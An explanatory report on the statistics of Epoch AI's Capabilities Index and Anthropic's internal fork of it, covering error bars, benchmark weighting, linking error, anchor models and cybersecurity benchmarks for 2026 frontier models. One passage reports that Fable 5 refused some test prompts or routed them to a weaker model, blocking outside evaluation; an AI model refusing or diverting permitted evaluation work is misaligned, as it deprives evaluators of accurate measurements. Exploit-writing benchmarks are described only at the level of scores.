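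The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays useful. A model's expected score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 / slope ECI points, which is 21 points at a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, leading models go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. A benchmark with a slope of 0.08 would stay useful for nearly four years, but it would measure each model less precisely.

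According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months, and seven of the latest 13 feed into the ECI. Epoch also launched MirrorCode, developed with METR, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch and may work on them for weeks. The best model scored 56%, close to the level at which a benchmark is most informative. But tests that run for weeks produce results slowly, and a new model's first index score has to be based on whatever results are ready.

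### Few results in the first days

Results for a new model arrive gradually, as the case of Fable 5 shows. In June 2026 Epoch published scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath for some older models, including recent Claude Opus models. Epoch promised to add Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models shortly, according to Backlist's collection of its posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that other testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

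If all results are equally informative, the error in a model's score falls with the square root of the number of results, so a model with four results has twice the error of a model with sixteen. Each result also has more influence when there are few. If one of four results is off by 8 index points, it moves a simple average by 2 points, whereas one of sixteen would move it by half a point. Indices for a single field are even more sensitive to individual results, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field before it gives a model a score there.

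### Hard benchmarks are uncertain too

The error formula treats difficulty and slope as known, which is least realistic for new, hard benchmarks. To see what happens when they are wrong, turn the logistic curve around. A score of p places the model at

capability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

Any error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty therefore carries over to the model's estimated capability. If the fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty by 3 points, it also overestimates the capability of a model tested only on that benchmark by 3 points.

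An error in the slope matters more the further the score is from 50%. At a slope of 0.21, a score of 95% puts the model 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The distance is 11.7 points if the true slope is 20% higher and 17.5 points if it is 20% lower.

An established benchmark has many models with scores spread over the middle of its curve, and those scores determine its difficulty and slope. A new, hard benchmark may have only two or three such scores, and they tend to come from the same models whose capability it is supposed to measure. Suppose only the newest model has solved anything on such a benchmark, and it scores 50%. Placing both the model and the benchmark at 175 fits that score as well as placing both at 185. The older models' scores near zero set a minimum for the benchmark's difficulty but no maximum. The only evidence against the higher placement is the new model's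 results on easier benchmarks, which provide little information. The benchmark becomes much more useful once several models have middling scores on it, which may not happen until the next generation of models comes out.

This dependence also makes the scores harder to compute. In Epoch AI's Bayesian fit, capability, difficulty and slope were so strongly correlated that the standard sampling method needed about 12,000 draws per run. Epoch first runs a short pilot fit to estimate the correlations, which reduces the number of draws needed to the usual 1,000.

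### Why intervals stretch upwards

A near-perfect score is stronger evidence against low capability than against high capability. The table below shows the size of this difference under Epoch's beta distribution, again with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.05. The last column gives the range of capabilities under which the observed score is at least a seventh as likely as it is under the best-fitting capability. This range corresponds to a 95% interval.

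| Observed score | Best-fitting distance from the benchmark's difficulty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.9 to +1.9 |
| 95% | +13.6 | +10.3 to +19.0 |
| 99% | +20.1 | +15.2 to +30.8 |

When a model scores 50% on a benchmark, the uncertainty range around its capability estimate extends equally far in both directions. At 99%, the range extends 4.9 points down and 10.7 points up, because models 20 and 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty get nearly the same score on it. A benchmark that the model mostly fails limits how high the estimate can go, because a much stronger model would have done better on it. Without such a benchmark, the upper end of the range depends on the assumed shape of the curve near 100% and on how the fit treats perfect scores.

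The published intervals show this pattern only faintly. In Epoch's September table, all seven models with scores above 158 have intervals that extend further up than down, but only slightly, with an average of 3.0 points up and 2.6 down. At the other end of the scale, LLaMA-7B's interval extends 10.4 points down and 7.4 up. The small difference among the leading models suggests that Epoch's benchmarks in September included enough hard tests to limit how high those models' scores could plausibly be.

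The most lopsided intervals belong to models in the middle of the scale, so they have another cause. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval that extends 14 points above the score and 3 below. The December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 135.2, with an interval that extends 2 points above and 11 below. Each score probably depends heavily on one or two results, so it changes a lot when resampling leaves them out.

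### How public scores moved after release

In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 ranked first of 198 models on the ECI with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. An aggregator gave Fable 5 a 90% interval of 156 to 169, but this is second-hand and so weaker evidence than Epoch's own tables.

If the interval is right, Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was weak evidence that it was the more capable model. A 90% interval 13 points wide corresponds to a standard error of about 4 points. If GPT-5.5 Pro's score was equally uncertain and the errors in the two scores were independent, the probability that Fable 5 was more capable was about 57%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the probability was about 65%.

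By 1 September, Fable 5's interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, half as wide as the one reported at launch. Halving an interval takes about four times as much information. That increase is plausible because the model had few results in June, but the two intervals may also come from different calculations.

The scores rose over the summer. At the end of July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an Epoch score of 159 for the newly released Opus 5, with Fable 5 still at 161.

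| Model | Earlier score | 1 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June and July) | 162.5 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 (July) | 161.6 | +2.6 |

The earlier scores are rounded, so each change could be off by half a point. All three changes are within the September intervals but larger than the gaps between the models. The Decoder listed GPT-5.6 Sol first in July, but in the September table it was fourth, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 5, and 1.4 points below first place.

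Changes in the data probably explain these shifts, since Epoch did not replace its fitting method until November. Epoch added benchmarks to the index and new models to the fit, and it changed some of the existing data. Its audit of FrontierMath corrected 42% of the problems, which raised scores for all models but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist.

At least some of the movement must have come from new results that affected individual models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 in July, so it must have had at least 160.5 then. It had 161.1 in September, so it gained at most about half a point, while Opus 5 gained more than two. New data could also have stretched the scale by narrowing the raw gap between the two anchor models, which would raise every score above 150, and the highest scores most. That would fit the similar gains of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but not the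 much smaller gain of GPT-5.6 Sol.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, different editions of Epoch's figures give 167, 166 and 169. Rounding alone could explain the difference between 167 and 166, since the underlying scores could be 166.6 and 166.4. The three-point spread is larger than Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's figures. Editions from before and after 4 November 2026 also use different methods, which matters most for models like Astra with many near-perfect scores. To isolate the effect of the method, Epoch would have to fit the same table of scores with both methods.

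### METR's time horizon has the same problem

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate at different task lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate this length well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including some that the model often fails.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so solving one more or one fewer would change the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore had little evidence about where the model starts to fail, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

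Epoch AI's original rule of thumb equates each doubling of METR's time horizon with 5 index points. By that conversion, METR's interval extends about 4.5 points below 16 hours and 9 points above. The reported launch interval for Fable 5 is almost the same size and shape, extending 5 points down and 8 up. The match is partly luck, since the models are different and the conversion is rough, but a shortage of hard test items should produce a long upper side in either measurement. METR responded by publishing a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", while Epoch and Anthropic publish a point estimate with an error bar.

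## How the choice of benchmarks moves the score

More results make an index score more precise only if they all measure the same ability. The ECI formula assumes that they do, so a model should score the same on a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark if both have the same difficulty and slope. But real models are better at some subjects than others. If a model is better at mathematics than its other results predict, its index score goes up when the index contains more mathematics and down when it contains less.

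### How much each benchmark counts

Each result, taken alone, implies a certain capability. The index score is roughly a weighted average of these readings:

index score ≈ sum of (weight × capability implied by each benchmark)

In Epoch's Bayesian fit, a result's weight is roughly its share of the total information, not a value someone sets by hand. A field can therefore dominate a model's score because it has many benchmarks, or because it has a few that are hard enough and whose scores rise sharply with capability. The weights also differ between models, so school mathematics affects a weak model's score considerably but a strong model's hardly at all.

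Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under item response theory. They discuss single questions, but the same is true of whole benchmarks. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. Suppose one model scores 70% on ARC-AGI and 40% on WeirdML, and another scores 40% and 70%, so both average 55%. A least-squares fit on these two results puts the first model at 148.1 and the second at 145.0, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. The fit weights the benchmarks by their slopes, although whether visual puzzles should count for more than machine-learning tasks depends on what a reader wants to know.

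### The evidence for one ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is Epoch's main reason for publishing a single number. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, choosing them so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. (One passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but only this order fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

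These correlations are rough, because with five shared models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. They also depend on how widely the models differ in capability. Epoch notes that its METR results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's ability in each field is its overall ability plus a separate deviation for that field. The correlation between two fields is then

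spread² / (spread² + deviation²)

where both terms are standard deviations, the first of overall ability among the models compared and the second of the field deviations. If the deviations are 4 points and the models come from many years, with a spread of 15 points, the correlation is 0.93. Among models from the same few months, with a spread of 3 points, it is 0.36. The models are equally uneven in both cases. So a high correlation across several years of models is compatible with the leading models changing places from one field to the next, and the leading models are usually the ones people want to compare.

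### The evidence for more than one

Anthropic's models are the best-documented case of uneven performance across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks than their general ECI predicts, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. The title of an earlier Epoch essay, "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", adds a second dimension to general capability.

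In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the one-ability assumption on a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot contained 548 configurations, each a model at one thinking setting, but only 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions.

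Zhu first used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor would in random data of the same size. Only the first factor met this test, explaining as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, or 79% of the total. The second explained less than one benchmark's worth of variation, when it needed about 1.6. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a separate factor.

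The second test gave a different answer. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, while three factors explained 81%. Squared error improved by only 0.037, but the 95% interval (0.019 to 0.055) excluded zero. Predictions for the eight other benchmarks improved by a similar amount, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, although those methods predicted the economic benchmarks less well overall.

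Zhu's data also suggest that the dominant factor partly reflects when models were released. Models' scores on it tracked their release dates fairly closely (R² of 0.505). In a three-factor version of the analysis, removing the effect of release date reduced the dominant factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, this fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero. But its direction fits the calculation above, and Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same release window.

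The number of abilities depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Of the earlier studies Zhu reviews, one found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60 models.

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model with four abilities per test-taker instead of one. In place of slope × (capability − difficulty), their curve uses

loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + loading₃ × ability₃ + loading₄ × ability₄ − difficulty

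In the four-ability version, a loading is how much an ability counts on a given benchmark, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks done with tools) and legacy question answering (older, mostly saturated tests). This version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than the single-ability version did, by about 1,000 ± 33 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy.

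Some of that margin probably arises because the researchers included groups of humans as test-takers. Most humans find the puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse, and a single ability cannot produce both patterns. The margin might be much smaller among AI models alone.

The four-ability version also needed more data than exists. Only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and the average test-taker had about six scores for estimating four abilities. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. A single number leaves out real differences between models, but there is too little public data to estimate four reliable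 ones.

### How Epoch calculates a score for one field

As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes scores for single fields alongside the general index, using a method described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics and software, Epoch takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and holds them fixed. It then fits each model's capability to the model's results in that field alone, using the older least-squares method. Both fields use only benchmarks already in the general index.

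A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as the formula predicts for a model with a general ECI of 170. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, 164 in software and 166 on the general index. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, its general score predicts a result of 52%. If the benchmark is a mathematics test, its mathematics score predicts 62%, and if it is a software test, its software score predicts about 48%.

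Field scores cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software. Suppose all models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else. The general fit gives each model only one capability, so it would account for the rapid rise in mathematics benchmark results by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes. Epoch then uses those slopes to calculate the mathematics field scores, which would therefore rise at an ordinary rate. Field scores would still show a sudden jump by one model, or a whole family of models moving ahead in one field.

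Epoch's error bars combine uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes with uncertainty from which results each model has. Epoch takes a set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit. It then draws a random sample of each model's results in the field (some results can appear twice and others not at all) and refits the model's capability. It repeats the sampling and refitting ten times for each of about 1,000 sets and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

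This range can be misleading for a model with only two benchmarks in a field, the minimum for a score. Half of the random samples then contain one of the two results twice, so, leaving aside uncertainty about the benchmarks, the range runs between the capabilities that the two results imply. Two independent and unbiased readings fall on opposite sides of the true value only half the time, so the "90%" interval would contain the true value about 50% of the time. If the two results happened to agree, the interval would look very precise.

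### How a different mix could reverse two models

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 leads in software by 167 to 164. Epoch's summary gives no mathematics score for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 must have scored below Astra's 170, which was a record according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

For illustration, assume that Fable 5.1 scores 163 in mathematics, one point below its general score, and that an index contains only these two fields. The weights below are invented too:

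| Mathematics | Software | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 168.2 | 164.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 167.0 | 165.0 |
| 30% | 70% | 165.8 | 165.8 |
| 20% | 80% | 165.2 | 166.2 |

Astra leads by four points on the mathematics-heavy set and trails by one on the most software-heavy set, although neither model's results change. The order reverses when mathematics has less than 30% of the weight. That threshold depends on the mathematics score assumed for Fable 5.1. It would be 23% if the score were 160 and 60% if it were 168. A real refit would also shift the threshold, because it would change the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and the distance between the anchor models.

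The real index covers more than these two fields. Giving mathematics a weight of one third would reproduce Astra's general score of 166, but would put Fable 5.1 at 165.7 instead of its actual 164. So either Fable 5.1's real mathematics score is well below 163, or benchmarks in other fields lower its general score.

Anthropic's internal index uses a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch's, so the indexes could rank these two models differently even if neither contains a mistake. Readers who care about one kind of work can use Epoch's online explorer to build a version of its index from benchmarks they choose.

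Sorting benchmarks into fields is approximate because most tasks need several abilities. The forum essay *a benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that is mainly sensitive to coding ability but also somewhat to mathematical ability. A model that improves only in mathematics might therefore also score slightly higher in software.

### Cybersecurity needed its own benchmarks

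The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI could not build a Cyber ECI from a subset of it. Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, refitted the whole table with the older least-squares method, and scored each model on the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general one. The general scores Epoch shows next to the Cyber ECI come from the separate, published fit, and the Cyber ECI may lag when that fit changes.

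Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced the first version of the Cyber ECI in June, with about fifteen benchmarks. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a weakness in software, and only one deals explicitly with defence. Attackers also need to find weaknesses in source code, but Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill. A high Cyber ECI is therefore mainly evidence that a model can write exploits. Epoch found it much less clear how far Mythos Preview had advanced in finding weaknesses.

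The choice of benchmarks can hide a difference between models, as the debate about Mythos Preview shows. Some commentators argued that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, many of the benchmarks they relied on were nearly saturated, and some results came from the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder tests of exploit writing showed a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

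Epoch also had to decide how to enter each benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a set of hacking puzzles in four difficulty levels. Epoch counts each level as a separate benchmark, which gives the puzzles more influence than a single average would. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 real weaknesses, many of which may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. Its makers estimated that 60% to 70% can be exploited that way, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploits 292 of the 898 therefore gets 50% instead of 33%. Epoch tried other ceilings and found that any value from 50% upwards gives similar results.

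Benchmarks also differ in their rules for counting a success. Some use a model's average success rate on a single attempt, while OpenAI's simulated networks give credit if any of 16 attempts works. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second. The fit can allow for this by treating the simulated networks as an easier benchmark, provided that every model's result on them follows the same rule.

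### Whether the distances on the scale are real

The distances between models depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, an objection that better benchmark selection would not answer. With the logistic curve and a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 90% on a benchmark corresponds to a gain of 22 points, and going from 90% to 99% adds 24. The cumulative curve of the normal distribution has a similar shape, but if it is stretched so that the first step is again 22 points, the second is only 18. Benchmark data may fit both curves about equally well.

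Changing the curve for all benchmarks at once makes little difference to the broad picture. One critic calculated a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their plain ranks. The assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from difficulty and slope, matters more because it lets the fit separate improvements in models from changes in benchmarks. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. People also design new benchmarks to separate current models. If the curves' shape changed gradually from one generation of benchmarks to the next, the index could show a change in the pace of progress that came from the tests rather than the models.

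Epoch AI defends the scale by arguing that an ECI value converts back into expected scores on real benchmarks, so comparisons between models are meaningful. This is a good defence of differences within one fit. If one model is five points ahead of another, the formula predicts how much better it will do on each benchmark, and anyone can check those predictions against results that the fit has not used. The predictions don't depend on the scale's spacing, because stretching part of the scale and redrawing every benchmark's curve to match would leave them unchanged.

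For that reason, accurate predictions cannot show that the spacing between scores is right. The index supports the claim that Astra will usually beat GPT-5 on a new benchmark that is neither too easy nor too hard for them. To conclude that Astra's advance over GPT-5 is four fifths as large as GPT-5's advance over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, we must also assume that the logistic curve is the right one.

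## Anthropic's internal index and the scores in its system cards

Anthropic fits the same logistic curve as Epoch, but to a different table of results. In section 2.3.6 of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic describes its index as a fork (an adapted copy) of Epoch's code. Outsiders can run the method on public benchmark scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers because most of the benchmarks behind them are internal.

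The day after publication, Anthropic revised the naming in that section to distinguish its fork from Epoch's public leaderboard, but the section's heading still uses the name ECI for the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay that analyses the jump in capability from earlier Claude models to Mythos Preview, also uses that name.

### Two blocks of results with a narrow overlap

The table behind the AECI has about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Most of its cells must be empty, because the internal benchmarks presumably have results mainly from Claude models.

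Anthropic fits both blocks together, so the difficulties of internal and public benchmarks are on one scale. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two blocks. Anthropic calls this connection sparse and says this is why AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

If an internal benchmark has results only from Claude models, its estimated difficulty depends on how good Claude models are at that kind of task. Suppose every Claude model is 3 index points better at software than at other work. A public software benchmark with results from many companies' models raises Claude's general score on Epoch's index. An internal software benchmark doesn't raise Claude's score, because the good results lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 3 points instead. The same strength can therefore count on one index and not on the other. A strength that only the newest Claude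 model has would count on both.

### Configurations as separate models

Anthropic treats each configuration as a separate model, so a model gets one index score when it writes out its reasoning before answering and another when it doesn't. For the trend over time, Anthropic uses only the highest-scoring configuration of each model. Epoch instead combines a model's best results from different settings into one index score.

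The two rules can give different results from the same data. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. In one configuration, a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in software. In another, it scores 70% on both. A least-squares fit, the kind Epoch still used in April 2026, gives both configurations a score of 158.5, because both average 70%. Epoch's rule would combine the 80% in mathematics with the better software score of 70%, which averages 75% and gives the model a score of 161.0. Anthropic's figure describes a configuration that somebody could run on all the tasks, while Epoch's describes what the model can do when somebody picks the best configuration for each benchmark.

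Taking the highest index score introduces an upward bias, as does Epoch's choice of the best result on each benchmark. The bias is probably small, because configurations tested on the same benchmarks share much of their error.

Safeguards are part of a configuration too, and they can change a result far more than thinking effort does. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results with and without safeguards for CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security weaknesses in open-source software. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 73.1%. With safeguards, the order reversed, with Opus 4.8 at 1.0% and Opus 4.7 at 7.1%. The scores with safeguards mostly measure how much the safeguards block.

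The Mythos Preview card doesn't specify which version of the model Anthropic used for the index. Most results in the card come from the final version with its safeguards, but the chapter that contains the index also discusses tests of a "helpful-only" version without them.

### Linking error

Linking error arises when two sets of results share too few models or benchmarks to place them reliably on one scale. The problem is familiar in educational testing. If two exam boards have only five pupils in common, a comparison of their grades depends on how those five happened to perform.

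A simple version shows how the error behaves. Suppose Anthropic had fitted the internal results separately and then converted them to the public scale with a straight line through the models that appear in both blocks. The standard error of the converted position is

s × √(1/k + (x − average)² / sum of squared distances)

Here k is the number of shared models and s is how far they typically scatter around the line. The position to convert is x, and "average" is the shared models' average position. The last term adds up the squares of the shared models' distances from that average. The table assumes a scatter of 2 points and shared models spread evenly over the positions 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150:

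| Position of the new model | Linking error with 5 shared models | Linking error with 20 shared models |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 158 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 165 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The error is smallest near the middle of the shared models' range and grows outside it. A new flagship model is usually stronger than all the shared models, so its position is an extrapolation. Anthropic's joint fit doesn't convert one scale into the other as a separate step, but it relies on the same few shared models, so its error should grow similarly.

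Results for the new model on public benchmarks would reduce the problem. The Mythos Preview card has such results for several, including SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. They are good links only if Anthropic and Epoch test under similar conditions. If Anthropic uses better tools or more attempts than Epoch, fitting the scores as if they came from the same test would count the effect of those differences as a difference in the model's capability.

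Anthropic's published error bars include only part of the linking error. According to the caption of its main chart, they come from refits on random 80% samples of the benchmarks, with no mention of a correction for the overlap between samples. Some refits leave out a benchmark that links the two blocks, so the error bars reflect some of the linking error. But every refit keeps the same models, so any error caused by the particular models the blocks share distorts all 100 refits in the same direction.

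### The anchor models

Linking error can also affect the score through the two anchor models that fix the scale. Anthropic does not name its anchors in section 2.3.6 of the Mythos Preview card. If it kept Epoch's, they are its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5, so the measured gap between them may depend on the sparse connection between the blocks.

Suppose the measured gap between the anchors is 5% too small, or 19 points instead of 20. The fit stretches those 19 points to 20 and stretches every other distance with them. The effect on other models depends on which anchor the fit has misplaced:

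| Correct score | Score if the fit puts GPT-5 one point too low | Score if the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet one point too high |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140.5 | 139.5 |
| 150 | 151.1 | 150.0 |
| 158 | 159.5 | 158.4 |
| 165 | 166.8 | 165.8 |
| 175 | 177.4 | 176.3 |

A model that should score 165 gets 166.8 in the first case and 165.8 in the second. GPT-5 would still score exactly 150 in both, but in the first case an equally good model would score 151.1. In both cases, the error grows the further a score is above 150.

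Anthropic may also have used the wrong anchor in its first chart. In 2024 it released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch uses the first as its anchor. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both Epoch and METR claims that the Mythos Preview chart mistakenly set the second at 130, and that Anthropic corrected this nine days later in the card for Opus 4.7. He bases this on the positions of the dots on the charts.

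The size of such a mistake depends on how much better the second Sonnet was. If it was 2 points better and GPT-5 stayed at 150, every distance on the first chart would be 11% too large. A model that should be at 158.3 would appear at 159.2, and one that should be at 145 would appear at 144.4. The mistake wouldn't affect the slope ratio, because stretching the scale multiplies the earlier and the recent gains by the same factor. But scores read off the two charts would be on different scales.

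### The choice of benchmarks

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It writes that a different but equally reasonable set could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. It used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it calls the "natural" distribution, and acknowledges that this is also a choice.

Anthropic chose the existing set of benchmarks for other purposes, so using it makes it harder to pick tests that produce a desired index score. But a company tracks the skills it is trying to improve. If Anthropic is working hard on software engineering, it will probably have many software benchmarks, and its models' progress there will count heavily in the index.

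Three cybersecurity tests in the Opus 4.8 card show how much the choice can matter. All three compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, without safeguards. The last column converts the difference between their scores into index points, assuming that each benchmark has a slope of 0.1:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Lead of Mythos Preview (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known weaknesses) | 78.8% | 83.1% | 3 |
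| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser's code engine) | 34% | 62% | 11 |
| Firefox exploits (complete attacks only) | 8.8% | 70.8% | 32 |

On ExploitBench, a model can earn up to 16 marks for intermediate steps, and the percentages are shares of that maximum on the version of the test with extra prompts. The real slopes are unknown and probably differ. The Firefox test may have a much steeper slope, because a complete attack needs several steps to succeed together, and the lead would then be smaller in index points. Anthropic doesn't list the benchmarks in the AECI, so these three may not be among them. Even so, the measured gap between the two models varies widely across three tests in one narrow field.

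Anthropic puts the gap between these two models on the AECI at 2.8 points, based on 11 evaluations. If the score were a simple average, replacing one evaluation that showed a 3-point lead with one that showed a 32-point lead would widen the gap by 2.6 points, almost doubling it. With 25 evaluations, the same replacement would widen it by only 1.2 points.

The problem persists in newer models. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cybersecurity tests. An index with more cybersecurity tests would place Mythos 5.1 further ahead of Opus 5.

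*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. This is plausible because developers constantly look at their internal results when deciding what to change, so a model can come to fit those tests even if it never sees the questions in training. Internal benchmarks also have an advantage, since unpublished questions cannot get into the training data from the web. Both effects may be present, and their sizes are unknown. The concern for comparisons between Claude models is that Anthropic may optimise for these benchmarks more than it used to.

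The same model's score on a benchmark can also change between cards. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 67% on CyberGym in the Mythos Preview card. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that it scores 74% in the Opus 4.7 card. At a slope of 0.1, that difference is worth 3.4 index points on this one benchmark. Anthropic attributes similar changes on two other tests to corrected grading errors and newer runs. An index score from an older card may therefore depend on results that Anthropic has since replaced.

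### The scores of spring 2026

A reader who wants exact numbers gets few from the early cards. Anthropic published the scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 only as points on a chart. The Opus 4.8 card is more specific, but its figures come from a smaller set of evaluations:

| System card | Date | AECI score of the new model | Error bar | Caveats and changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Chart only | Chart only; "quite large" in the text | First use of the index; few benchmarks at the model's level; score depends on benchmark selection |
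| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Chart only | No figures | Lower anchor corrected, according to the consultant |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spring 2026 | 155.5 | No figures in the text | 11 evaluations instead of 25; on the same 11, Opus 4.7 scores 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3 |

The counts of 25 and 11 evaluations are small for an index with hundreds of benchmarks. The large table helps estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, but a new model's position depends on its own results. If all evaluations were equally informative, using 11 instead of 25 would increase the error by about 50%.

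Anthropic recalculated the scores of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the smaller set, so the three figures are comparable. The recalculated 158.3 for Mythos Preview may differ from the score charted in that model's own card, so anyone quoting it should mention the 11 evaluations.

Because the three models share the same benchmarks, the differences between their scores are more reliable than the scores themselves, but they still contain the models' individual strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that, on a single benchmark, a model typically performs 4 points better or worse than its general capability, independently of the other models. The standard error of a difference over 11 benchmarks is then

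4 × √(2/11) = 1.7 points

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 1.4 points, so under this assumption the probability that it is the more capable model is about 79%. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by 2.8 points, which gives a probability of about 95%. It is therefore fairly safe to rank Mythos Preview above the two Opus models, but the order of those two is much less certain. Other results in the card also lean toward Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7. It did better on ExploitBench, CyberGym and the Firefox test, but the two were roughly equal at finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in open-source software.

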